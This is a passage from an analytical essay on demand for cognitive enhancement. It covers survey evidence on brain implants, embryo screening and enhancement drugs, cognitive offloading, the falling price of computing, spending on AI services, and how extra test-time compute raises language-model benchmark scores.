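None of these experiments involved software, so what follows is inference. Suppose a woman can spend an hour on a tax return that is worth $30 to her or on a letter worth $20. If she does the tax return, she gives up the letter. A program with one processor faces the same choice. If it can rent a second processor for $1 an hour, it can do both tasks, and the cost of doing the tax return falls from the $20 letter to $1 in rent. An agent that can run several tasks at once therefore faces much less of the opportunity cost that Kurzban and colleagues describe, as long as more hardware is for sale. If all the available chips are busy, the program has to choose between tasks as she does.

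Fatigue is less likely to carry over to AI systems. A processor uses electricity, but it does not need rest after an hour of hard calculation, as a brain might. A program could still have a bottleneck that extra processors would not remove, for example if one step had to finish before the next could start.

Software may have no counterpart to the unpleasantness of mental effort. If frustration only reflects what a person is giving up, a program without the feeling still gives something up and needs some way to take that into account, which could be as simple as comparing two numbers. If frustration deters people beyond that, as it may have done with the older adults who gave up $1.60 of a $2 offer, the program would lack one of the things that discourages people from thinking hard. It would then be more willing to use compute than a person in its place would be to exert effort, even if both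 cared equally about the result.

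## Surveys and choice experiments on enhancing the mind

School costs years of wages, stimulants can keep people awake, and hard thinking is often unpleasant. A survey can remove these drawbacks by asking people to imagine an enhancement that is safe, free and effortless. If many people still turn it down, the drawbacks can't be the only reason they do so little to improve their minds. The method's weakness is that respondents' answers have no consequences for them.

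### Brain implants

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* covers a March 2016 survey of 4,726 American adults, a sample size reported by the technology news site Digital Trends. Respondents read that doctors might one day implant a small computer chip in the brains of healthy people, "giving people a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". Of those who read this, 32 per cent said they would want the chip and 66 per cent said they would not.

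Pew Research Center also asked how large an improvement would be appropriate. Of those surveyed, 47 per cent approved of a chip that kept people at their own peak, 39 per cent of one that took them well past it, and 30 per cent of one that took them far beyond any human so far. If people wanted mental power purely as a means to other things, they should prefer the larger gain at the same price. But Pew asked whether each use was "taking technology too far", which is partly a question about other people, and someone could want a brilliant mind for herself but not for her competitors.

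Of the respondents, 51 per cent thought the chip would be meddling with nature, and 46 per cent thought it no different from other ways of bettering oneself. Since 66 per cent didn't want the chip, at least 15 per cent of respondents rejected it without having that objection. Half said irreversible effects would make the chip less acceptable, and a third said an off switch would make it more acceptable.

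Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, a random subset of whom were asked about enhancement. Asked about widespread use of chips that let people process information far faster and more accurately, 56 per cent called it a bad idea for society. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) nevertheless reported that six in ten Americans would consider a chip they could turn on and off, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's own summary that few people wanted one. A switch may make the idea less objectionable to people who still don't want brain surgery.

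### Choosing embryos for their prospects at school

Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can pay to have their embryos' genes tested before choosing one. The newest tests add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict traits such as how far a child will go in education. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked each of 6,823 Americans about one of three services: this kind of screening, gene editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Respondents were asked to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. For the genetic services, they also had to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already using IVF.

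| Service | Average stated likelihood of using it | Share more than 50% likely to use it | Share with no moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 34% | 28% | 41% |
| Embryo screening | 43% | 38% | 58% |
| Exam course | 69% | 68% | 76% |

The exam course is a useful benchmark because hardly anybody finds it disturbing. Its average was still 31 points short of certainty, so something other than distaste for genetics must hold many parents back. One reason is that the gain is small. If 50 families used the service, on average one more child would attend a top college. A parent could not be swayed by that and still care a great deal about her child's mind. The average for embryo screening was another 26 points lower, which is a rough measure of how much the genetic method itself puts people off. It may be an underestimate because, unlike screening, the course takes up a teenager's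 weekends.

People with a university degree were more willing to use embryo screening than people without one (48 against 40 per cent). Meyer and colleagues suggest that parents may want their children to match their own education. That is a reason to want a child with a degree, and only indirectly a reason to want a child with a better mind. Embryo screening also changes which child is born rather than improving anybody's mind.

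According to UCLA Anderson Review, the same people might answer differently if they knew more about the technology. *Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2023) also found high approval among Americans, along with substantial concerns.

### Restoring a mind or improving it

Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, tested which features of a treatment deter people. In October 2025 they had 5,556 American adults each read a randomly varied description of one imaginary treatment. The treatment improved skin, resistance to infection, or memory and concentration. It worked through an implant or gene editing, and it either restored people to a typical level or took them beyond it. Every treatment had a 1 per cent chance of side effects, either mild, such as a rash, or severe, such as neurological damage.

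Overall, 53 per cent said they would adopt the treatment, as did 51 per cent of those who read about memory and concentration. Severe side effects lowered adoption by 5.2 percentage points. Describing the treatment as going beyond typical levels lowered it by 5.5 points, and by about 7.9 points when the treatment was for the mind. Gene editing did not lower adoption on average, and people accepted it slightly more often than implants.

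Immordino and colleagues then asked those who had refused the mental treatment whether a higher salary would change their minds. Respondents could name any rise up to a doubling, or tick a box saying they would refuse regardless of the benefit. Of everyone who had read about the mental treatment, about half accepted at once, a sixth would accept for enough money, and a third ticked the box. Those who refused a health treatment could name extra years of healthy life instead, and 22 per cent of everyone who had read about a health treatment said they would refuse regardless of the benefit.

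Across the two kinds of treatment, 32 per cent of participants refused outright when the aim was to go beyond typical levels, and 22 per cent when it was to restore them. Severe side effects raised refusals much less, from 26 to 29 per cent. Immordino and colleagues take this as a sign that many people hold a principle that no benefit can outweigh.

That may be true of some, but there are more ordinary explanations. Repairing a damaged memory helps a person more than sharpening a good one, so people might refuse the second more often because they see little point in it. Ticking a box to refuse is also quicker than working out a price. The salary offer was a poor one for many, since about 24 per cent of the sample was 65 or older and a pay rise is worth nothing to a pensioner. Age could therefore help explain why more people refused outright in the mental scenarios than in the health ones.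 It can't explain the gap between restoring and improving, because random assignment spread the pensioners evenly between the two.

### Traits that people regard as themselves

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies on which parts of the mind people are willing to change, asking healthy young people about drugs that would improve their social, emotional or cognitive traits. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants first rated how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity. They rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness lowest, followed by ability in languages and mathematics. Concentration was seventh from the bottom, and self-control and creativity were in the middle. Motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness were rated highest.

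The more fundamental a trait seemed, the less willing people were to take a pill for it. Episcopal Café's *Few wish to be more kind* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's summary that few people wanted more empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness. Participants most often mentioned concerns about authenticity, feeling that a kinder person produced by a pill would not really be them.

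An experiment with advertising slogans counts against the explanation that people simply thought they were kind enough already. Some slogans presented the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self and others as enhancing it. A hypothetical shyness pill, for example, might be advertised as letting the real you come out or as making you more than you are. The enabling slogans increased interest in a drug for a fundamental trait, and people no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental ones. A slogan can't change how shy someone is, so the difference can't come from how much the participants needed the drug.

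People's reluctance to become someone else resembles the vegetarian's refusal, in Bostrom's argument, to take a pill that would make her crave meat. But this reluctance is weakest for memory, wakefulness and mathematics, which are what most people mean by thinking better, so it explains little of the weak demand for cognitive enhancement in that narrow sense. It could matter more for motivation and self-control, which a student needs to make use of a good memory.

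Riis and colleagues found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legalised, but no more likely to want to take it. According to Mind Hacks, people's views on banning enhancements were based on fairness and competition. *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (2018) suggests that people may reason morally about what institutions do but not about limited uses by individuals.

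Immordino and colleagues found something close to the reverse. In their own explanations, 26 per cent of people who would never adopt the treatment raised moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the rate among adopters. Yet only about 13 per cent of them wanted a ban. The two results come from different groups and technologies, so this isn't a failed replication. A student considering a memory pill before an exam may worry about cheating, while a pensioner considering gene editing may worry about playing God.

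### Who says yes

Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, tested in two laboratory studies in Austria whether people with certain traits are more willing to enhance themselves. Participants rated their willingness to use various methods on a scale from 1 to 6. In the first study, memory training averaged 4.80, drugs 3.11 and brain implants 2.31. Grinschgl and colleagues call methods that take practice "active" and methods such as drugs and implants "passive". The table gives the correlation between each trait and acceptance in the first study, then in the second.

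| Trait | Active methods | Passive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Measured intelligence | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Self-estimated intelligence | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16, 0.04 | −0.17, −0.08 |
| Interest in science fiction | 0.23, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.30 |

People with higher intelligence scores were somewhat keener on training, but intelligence made no difference to the acceptance of drugs and implants. This is evidence against the idea that people seek enhancement mainly to make up for a weakness, since low scorers would then be the keenest. Interest in science fiction was the most consistent predictor. Fans may find implants less strange because they have read about them, or people who like new technology may be drawn to both. But a correlation of 0.3 explains only about 9 per cent of the differences between people, and all the predictors together explained between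 13 and 19 per cent.

Purity norms are beliefs that people should keep body and spirit undefiled. In *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023) studied 257 people and found that those with stronger purity norms were less accepting of active methods. Purity norms did not predict acceptance of drugs and implants, where one would most expect them to matter, and the two later studies didn't measure these norms. But Immordino and colleagues found that people who cared more about sanctity were less supportive of enhancement, particularly when it went beyond treatment or involved genes.

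### Which objections would survive a safe and cheap enhancement

In their second study, Grinschgl and colleagues asked 197 people to explain each choice. They collected 368 explanations for refusing a passive method (drugs, electrical brain stimulation or implants) and 116 for refusing an active one. Each explanation could include several reasons. The table combines these with Pew's 2016 figures.

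| Reason for refusing | How often people gave it | If enhancement were safe and free |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Health in 45% and safety in 35% of refusals of passive methods | Would mostly disappear |
| Effort | 41% of refusals of active methods | Would remain for training |
| Fairness | 73% of Pew's respondents expected chips to increase inequality | Unequal access would disappear, but not the advantage over people who decline |
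| Naturalness | 51% of Pew's respondents, but 5% of refusals of passive methods | Would remain |
| Identity | 8% of refusals of passive methods | Would remain, but depends on the description |
| Distrust | 17% of Pew's respondents who thought chips immoral feared misuse, such as hacking | Would remain until people trusted whoever made and controlled the device |
| No need | 6% of refusals of passive methods, 16% of active | Would remain |

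How often people object that enhancement is unnatural depends on how they are asked. Half the public agrees that a chip crosses a line when Pew suggests the idea, but hardly any of the Austrian participants raised it unprompted. Those participants were also mostly young and recruited largely through a university, so the sample may explain part of the difference.

Distrust of sellers can look like a worry about safety. A researcher can tell people to assume that a chip is safe, but a company can't, and 74 per cent of Pew's respondents expected chips to go on sale before anyone fully understood their effects. Some of the Austrians who refused enhancement said they would reconsider if a method had rigorous evidence behind it, so their objection was to taking the sellers' word.

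Most of these reasons can coexist with a drive for a better mind. Someone who fears side effects or dislikes the effort is put off by the drawbacks of enhancement, and someone who thinks a chip is against God's plan is protecting something she values more. Only the people who said they had no need of a better mind clearly lack the drive, and they gave about 39 of the 484 refusals, or 8 per cent. The true share could be higher, because indifferent people have less reason to volunteer for a study on cognitive enhancement and may prefer a more respectable excuse.

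### What people say and what they would do

Of the 197 participants, 178 said they would use memory training. Many brain-training apps are cheap and take a few minutes a day, and Grinschgl and colleagues report that the two best known have over 50 million users each, but that is far fewer than nine in ten people. Saying yes on a questionnaire takes none of the effort of training.

Immordino and colleagues' respondents also seem unlikely to do what they said they would. A 1 per cent chance of lasting neurological damage lowered adoption by only about five percentage points, whether the treatment was for wrinkles or for preventing infections. Patients in a surgeon's office would probably take such a risk more seriously. When asked what they would pay, some respondents named sums so implausibly large that the researchers had to trim the figures. Seventy-one per cent had never heard of these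 technologies or knew little about them.

Small changes in wording can substantially change survey results. Immordino and colleagues' estimates imply that about 50 per cent of people would accept an implant that raised memory and concentration beyond typical levels with mild side effects. Pew's figure for a chip with a similar purpose was 32 per cent. Americans may have become more accepting between 2016 and 2025, but the descriptions also differed. Pew described surgery to put a computer chip in the brain, while Immordino and colleagues described a small device "placed on or within the body", which sounds more like a hearing aid.

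### When other people enhance themselves

Other people's choices could raise demand by making a method seem safe or normal, or by putting non-users at a disadvantage. One Austrian who refused a passive method said they would probably join in if it became the norm, so as not to be left behind.

Meyer and colleagues measured this effect by telling half of their respondents that one in ten people in their position used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did. The higher figure raised willingness by five percentage points for embryo screening and by four each for gene editing and the exam course. The effect is small. If people did what they said, and each further 10 percentage points of users raised willingness by the same amount, then starting from one user in ten, about 40 per cent of IVF couples would choose screening. Their example would persuade another two in a hundred, and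 uptake would level off at around 43 per cent.

Real competition may influence people more than a sentence about it in a questionnaire. South Korean parents can see how many hours of tutoring their neighbours' children get, and they pay accordingly. Personality may also matter. PsyPost's *Dark Triad personality traits linked to more favorable attitudes toward cognitive enhancement* (2021) describes research in which a competitive climate was associated with more favourable attitudes to enhancement drugs only among people who scored high on manipulative, narcissistic or callous traits.

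Attitudes can also change faster than any of these experiments suggest. Meyer and colleagues recall that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, over 60 per cent supported it and would consider using it. The number of American babies born through such techniques then more than tripled between 1996 and 2017.

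## Spending on thinking done outside the head

In a 2016 Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans did not want a brain chip. Yet *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* reports that the vast majority of people use external aids, such as phone reminders and kitchen alarms, to remember things. Such external cognition leaves a person unchanged, unlike schooling, pills and implants. If people want the results of good thinking but dislike the drawbacks of internal enhancement, we would expect them to use and pay for a lot of external cognition.

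### When people use an outside aid

Psychologists call the use of such aids cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that reduces how much thinking a task requires. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Offloading may give a person the same result with less effort or a better result than she could have reached alone, and only the second is clearly an enhancement.

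Risko and Dunn's *Offloading items from memory* reports an experiment in which people had to remember letters, in one part from memory alone and in another with the option of writing them down. The people who remembered least without help wrote most often when they could. In other studies, people who rated their own memory poorly also relied more on external aids, even when their ratings did not match how well they remembered. Grinschgl and colleagues found the opposite pattern for memory training, which appealed slightly more to people with high intelligence scores.

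Gilbert ran a similar experiment in which people had to remember to do something later and could set reminders. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* reports that reminders improved performance and that people set more of them as the task got harder. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, offloading can cut memory errors in experiments to a tenth or less.

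Reminders also take time and effort to set. If a reminder cuts a man's chance of forgetting an errand from one in ten to one in a hundred, and he loses 30 minutes each time he forgets, the reminder saves him 2.7 minutes on average. That is well worth the 20 seconds it takes to set. For a daily routine that he forgets only once in a thousand times, even a perfect reminder would save him less than two seconds on average, so he is better off relying on his memory.

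Even small differences in time and effort affect how much people offload mental work. In one standard task, people copy a coloured pattern from one window on a screen to another, and have to open the first window to see the pattern. They can memorise most of it in one look, or offload the remembering by reopening the window as they go. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reports that people offload more when a tool responds without delay and takes fewer steps to use. *Get the unbalance right* cites evidence that they tend to offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if an experimenter has let them do so before.

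### Other people, libraries and institutions

Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people used one another as thinking tools long before they had computers. We ask a colleague to remind us of a meeting, or consult a lawyer because she knows something we don't. Writing lets us use the knowledge of people who are far away or dead. An engineer can go to a library and look up the strength of a steel beam that somebody tested fifty years ago, instead of repeating the test.

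The person using the library has to trust it. In the experiments reported in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to lists that people had stored outside their heads. People rarely noticed, and often came to remember the added items as their own. Organizations pay auditors, editors and archivists partly to help prevent this kind of tampering.

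A group can also judge better than any of its members. If each member of a committee is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and they judge independently, a majority vote of 11 members is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 members it is right about 98 per cent. The improvement is much smaller if members tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all read the same newspaper.

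Dividing a problem lets people with little training help solve it. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned these into instructions, and sixty to eighty others only had to add and subtract.

Coordination takes up some of the time that extra people add. If everyone on a project works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that keeping up with each colleague, a group of n people has n × (40 − 0.5 × (n − 1)) hours a week left for the work itself.

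| People in the group | Hours each spends on colleagues | Hours left for the work, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 29.5 | 630 |
| 80 | 39.5 | 40 |

Beyond about 40 people, each new member takes up more working time than she adds. Firms use managers to reduce this loss. If the 80 people are split into eight teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, the group has 2,812 hours for the work instead of 40. But what one team learns then reaches another through two leaders, who may leave out the important part.

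Scientists avoid many meetings by publishing, since thousands of people can read a result without speaking to its discoverer. But referees spend time checking papers, and readers spend time searching for them. States can make everybody contribute to a census, a weather service or basic research that no household would buy alone. They also impose forms, rules and delays, and a mistake by the central government affects everyone.

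People all over the world have put great effort into these institutions, though few did so to think better. A king may want a census to collect taxes, and a clerk takes a job for the wages. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on anyone valuing thinking for its own sake.

### The price and quantity of computation

Machines eventually took over the adding and subtracting. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he estimated that the computing a constant dollar or an hour's labour could buy had grown by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900.

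Most of this improvement happened after 1940. Efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, but from 1940 to 2001 computer power grew by 55 per cent a year, doubling about every 19 months, according to Nordhaus's 2001 version. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

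The price elasticity of demand determines whether people spend more on computation when its price falls. It is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10 per cent price cut leads people to buy 5 per cent more, the elasticity is −0.5, which economists often write without the minus sign. Written that way, an elasticity below 1 means that people spend less in total when the price falls, and one above 1 means that they spend more, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

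When a price falls as far as the price of computing has, small differences in elasticity have very large effects on spending. If the price falls to 1/k of its old level and the elasticity is a constant e, the quantity bought is multiplied by k^e and total spending by k^(e−1). After a trillionfold fall, an elasticity of 0.9 would leave spending at about a sixteenth of its old level, while an elasticity of 1.1 would raise it to about 16 times that level.

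Total spending on calculation has clearly risen, because nobody in 1900 spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and a few companies now do. The price has fallen to a trillionth of what it was, so the quantity must have grown more than a trillionfold. That fits an elasticity above 1, but there are more and richer people today, and they use computers for many things besides calculating. A phone playing a film performs billions of operations without helping its owner to think. The long record therefore doesn't show how much of the growth was a response to price.

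An agent can buy much more compute while spending less on it. If the price fell by 90%, the program with the $100 task would buy 63 units instead of 7, but its bill would fall from $7 to $6.30. Its elasticity of demand is therefore about 0.95.

### How buyers of AI respond to price

Researchers can study price more closely in the market for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Software developers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

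Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, which was state of the art in 2023, cost a thousandth as much two years later. Buyers could have cut their bills almost to nothing by accepting that quality, but they moved to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly the same. Their total spending rose. The paper cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on this kind of access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

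*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) also used OpenRouter's records and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Its lead author works at the venture capital firm a16z. The table compares this result with the estimates of Demirer and colleagues.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 |
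| Open models and their providers on the same day | 0.55 |
| The same, allowing for differences between models | 1.08 |
| The same model on the same day, allowing also for lasting differences between providers | 1.11 |

The first two figures understate the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more use. The last two largely avoid this problem, since several companies run the same open model and charge different prices for it. But they overstate how much total demand responds to price. When one company cuts its price, some of its new customers have only switched from another, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper providers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total demand has an elasticity well below 1 in the short run. They expect a larger response over several years, as firms work out what to use the models for.

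Buyers also use less than the best available model for most tasks. In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of ability, while the best scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators the least capable. Buyers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear near the top of search results) and $0.17 for translation. Developers buy more intelligence for tasks where it earns more, just as the program bought more compute for the $1,000 task.

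### Who uses AI assistants and who pays

By late 2024, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used AI tools, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a similar stage (Fruits and Stout, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*). By comparison, about 2 per cent of American adults reported using stimulants for non-medical purposes in 2015.

OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users in December 2026 (ПРАЙМ, *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов*, 2026). The earlier figures in the table come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which collected them from OpenAI's announcements, except for the first two counts of paying users, which are press estimates.

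| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 15.5 million | 5% |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million | 35 million | 5% |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 59 million | about 7% |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | over 100 million | about 8% |

ПРАЙМ reported that the number of paying users had doubled from 50 million in February to 100 million in December, but the February figure left out more than 9 million business users. With them included, the rise was about 70 per cent. Some of the 100 million have subscriptions bought by their employers.

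More than nine in ten users pay nothing. A free service attracts both people who would pay a lot for it and people who would stop using it if it cost a dollar, so the number of users is weak evidence of how strongly they want it. The number does show that very many people will use external cognition when it is free, takes little effort and doesn't intervene in their brains. The rising share of users who pay is better evidence of strong demand, though it partly reflects employers' decisions.

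Use per person also seems to be growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individuals use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that people first used it for writing and coding and now also use it to look up facts and ask about finances and health. He said its volume of search-like queries was about a fifth of Google's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI did not explain the comparison, and that an outside estimate from mid-2025 was 12 per cent.

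Not all of this is cognitive enhancement. ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that over half the use of openly available models on OpenRouter was for role-play and storytelling. Someone may enjoy an hour of role-play without learning, remembering or deciding anything better.

### What companies spend on compute

The largest sums come from companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investment in 2026, up from a January forecast of about $640 billion. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The expected total for 2026 is about 90 times the $8 billion that Omohundro gave for the human self-improvement industry in 2008, although company investment and customer purchases are different kinds of spending.

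Only part of the total is for AI. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing Financial Times figures, reports that most of the quarter's money went to chips and data centers. Those data centers also store photographs, run online shops and handle ordinary web searches, and Amazon's investment includes warehouses.

The companies could apparently sell more compute than they have. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries by outside suppliers. In Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft's chief financial officer says demand still exceeds supply. She has an interest in saying so, but the company's cloud revenue had grown by 48 per cent.

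Investors are less enthusiastic. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day after it reported its results. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that only 16 per cent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending. PYMNTS Intelligence also found that the same four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in during their latest quarters. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

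### Whether bought answers replace thinking

A student who asks a chatbot to write her essay gets an essay but may not think any better, and may think worse if she gets out of practice. If people mostly use AI in this way, its popularity is evidence that they want to avoid thinking, which the experiments on mental effort would lead us to expect.

Offloading can become a habit. *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which one group answered difficult trivia questions with Google and another answered from memory. Both groups then received easier questions and could use Google. The people who had used it before were more likely to use it again, and 30 per cent of them did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory.

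Offloading can also free people to learn something else. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who could save a list of words on a computer learned the next list more easily, because the first interfered with it less. Neither experiment measured how offloading affects a person's abilities over years, and Risko told Technology Networks in 2016 that there was little research on its long-term effects. Both experiments also tested memory, whereas a chatbot can take over reasoning, so a student who relies on one could lose more than a few facts.

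Even if a student loses skills by relying on an assistant, that would not show that she has no use for better thinking. With a reliable assistant, she may make better decisions than she ever did alone, as a patient may with a good doctor. Her weaker skills start to matter when the service fails, raises its price or gives her a wrong answer that she can no longer recognise.

How buyers respond when the price of AI help falls helps to show whether they want to avoid effort or get better results. Someone who only wanted to avoid effort could keep the same quality of help and pay much less. The buyers on OpenRouter kept paying about as much per token and got more capable models, as we would expect if they wanted better results. However, most of them were developers and companies building products, so their choices are weaker evidence about what a student wants.

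### Profit, competition and personal motives

A company buys compute because it expects to make money or fears losing customers to a rival, and neither motive requires its executives to want better minds for themselves. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their company's AI budget and 73 per cent expected to raise it, though many expected to wait years for a payoff. As in the South Korean tutoring race, a buyer may keep paying because it would be worse off if it alone stopped.

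Companies also escape many of the drawbacks that put individuals off. A firm can rent a thousand more processors without giving up four years' wages, having surgery, enduring tedium or changing its goals, and its shareholders provide the money. Its spending is therefore good evidence of how an organisation behaves when it can buy extra cognition and profit from it, which is why some people would rather compare AI systems with organisations than with individuals.

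Individuals spend much less. If all 100 million paying users of ChatGPT spent $20 a month, they would spend $24 billion a year, about 3 per cent of what the four companies expect to invest in 2026. Most individuals pay nothing, and some of those who pay are buying entertainment or convenience. Still, over a billion people now use a kind of outside help that hardly anyone had five years ago, and people in the memory experiments used aids more when the task was hard and the aid was quick. Someone who turned down a brain chip in Pew's survey may therefore have had a fairly ordinary wish to think better, much of which her phone already satisfied.

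## What extra hardware, parallel copies and retraining do for AI systems

Because an AI system is software, its owner can improve its thinking in ways that aren't possible for people, such as renting more processors to run it. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists such improvements for AI systems and for uploads, which are human minds copied into software. Better hardware would let such a mind think faster or do more things at once. It could also improve its own algorithms, add new mental modules and change its own motivations. It could copy itself, pass skills from one copy to another and co-operate perfectly with its copies. Sotala expected the pace of these improvements to depend largely on how hardware grew and how easy minds were to modify.

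Researchers have since measured how much some of these advantages help language models. The owner of a trained model can let it work on a task for longer, run several copies of it, or retrain it.

### Letting a model work for longer

A language model writes one token at a time, and models trained to reason write out their working before they answer. Letting a model write more is the simplest way to give it more test-time compute. The extra tokens don't change its parameters, so it doesn't get better at each step, but they give it room to try another approach, run a program or check a result. Faster chips produce the tokens sooner. Adding more chips speeds up a single line of reasoning only up to a point, because each token depends on the ones before it.

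*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the extra tokens help. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran six leading models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model could submit many answers in a run, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table compares average scores at testers' usual token budget with scores at a much larger one. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

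| Benchmark | Tasks | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
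| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain per doubling is about a hundred times larger at the top of the table than at the bottom. FrontierMath's gain of 3.5 points is not far below the 5 points assumed earlier for the program with the $100 and $1,000 tasks. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain. The TerminalBench figure is extrapolated from less than half a doubling.

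SWE-Bench Pro results look flat partly because testers already allow so many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent, so most of the benefit came at budgets below where the table starts.

Even when a score rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, the gain per token falls. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds about 3.5 points, and so does going from 5 million to 10 million, which takes five times as many extra tokens.

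Longer tasks need more compute before a model can succeed at all. AISI compared the time skilled people need for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any AI system used to complete them. Tokens grew roughly in line with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long would therefore need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. (AISI also offers round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Those imply much steeper growth, so they can't be more than loose illustrations.)

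For the hacking tasks, AISI estimated the longest task, in human working time, that a model could complete four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. On average, each doubling of the token budget made it about 1.6 times as long.

### Where more thinking stops helping

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful once any answer was right, even if the model later abandoned it, so the scores in the table could not have fallen as models used more tokens. When they marked only the first or the last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it.

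Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give the arithmetic of second thoughts. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that revision spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − p) × r − p × d

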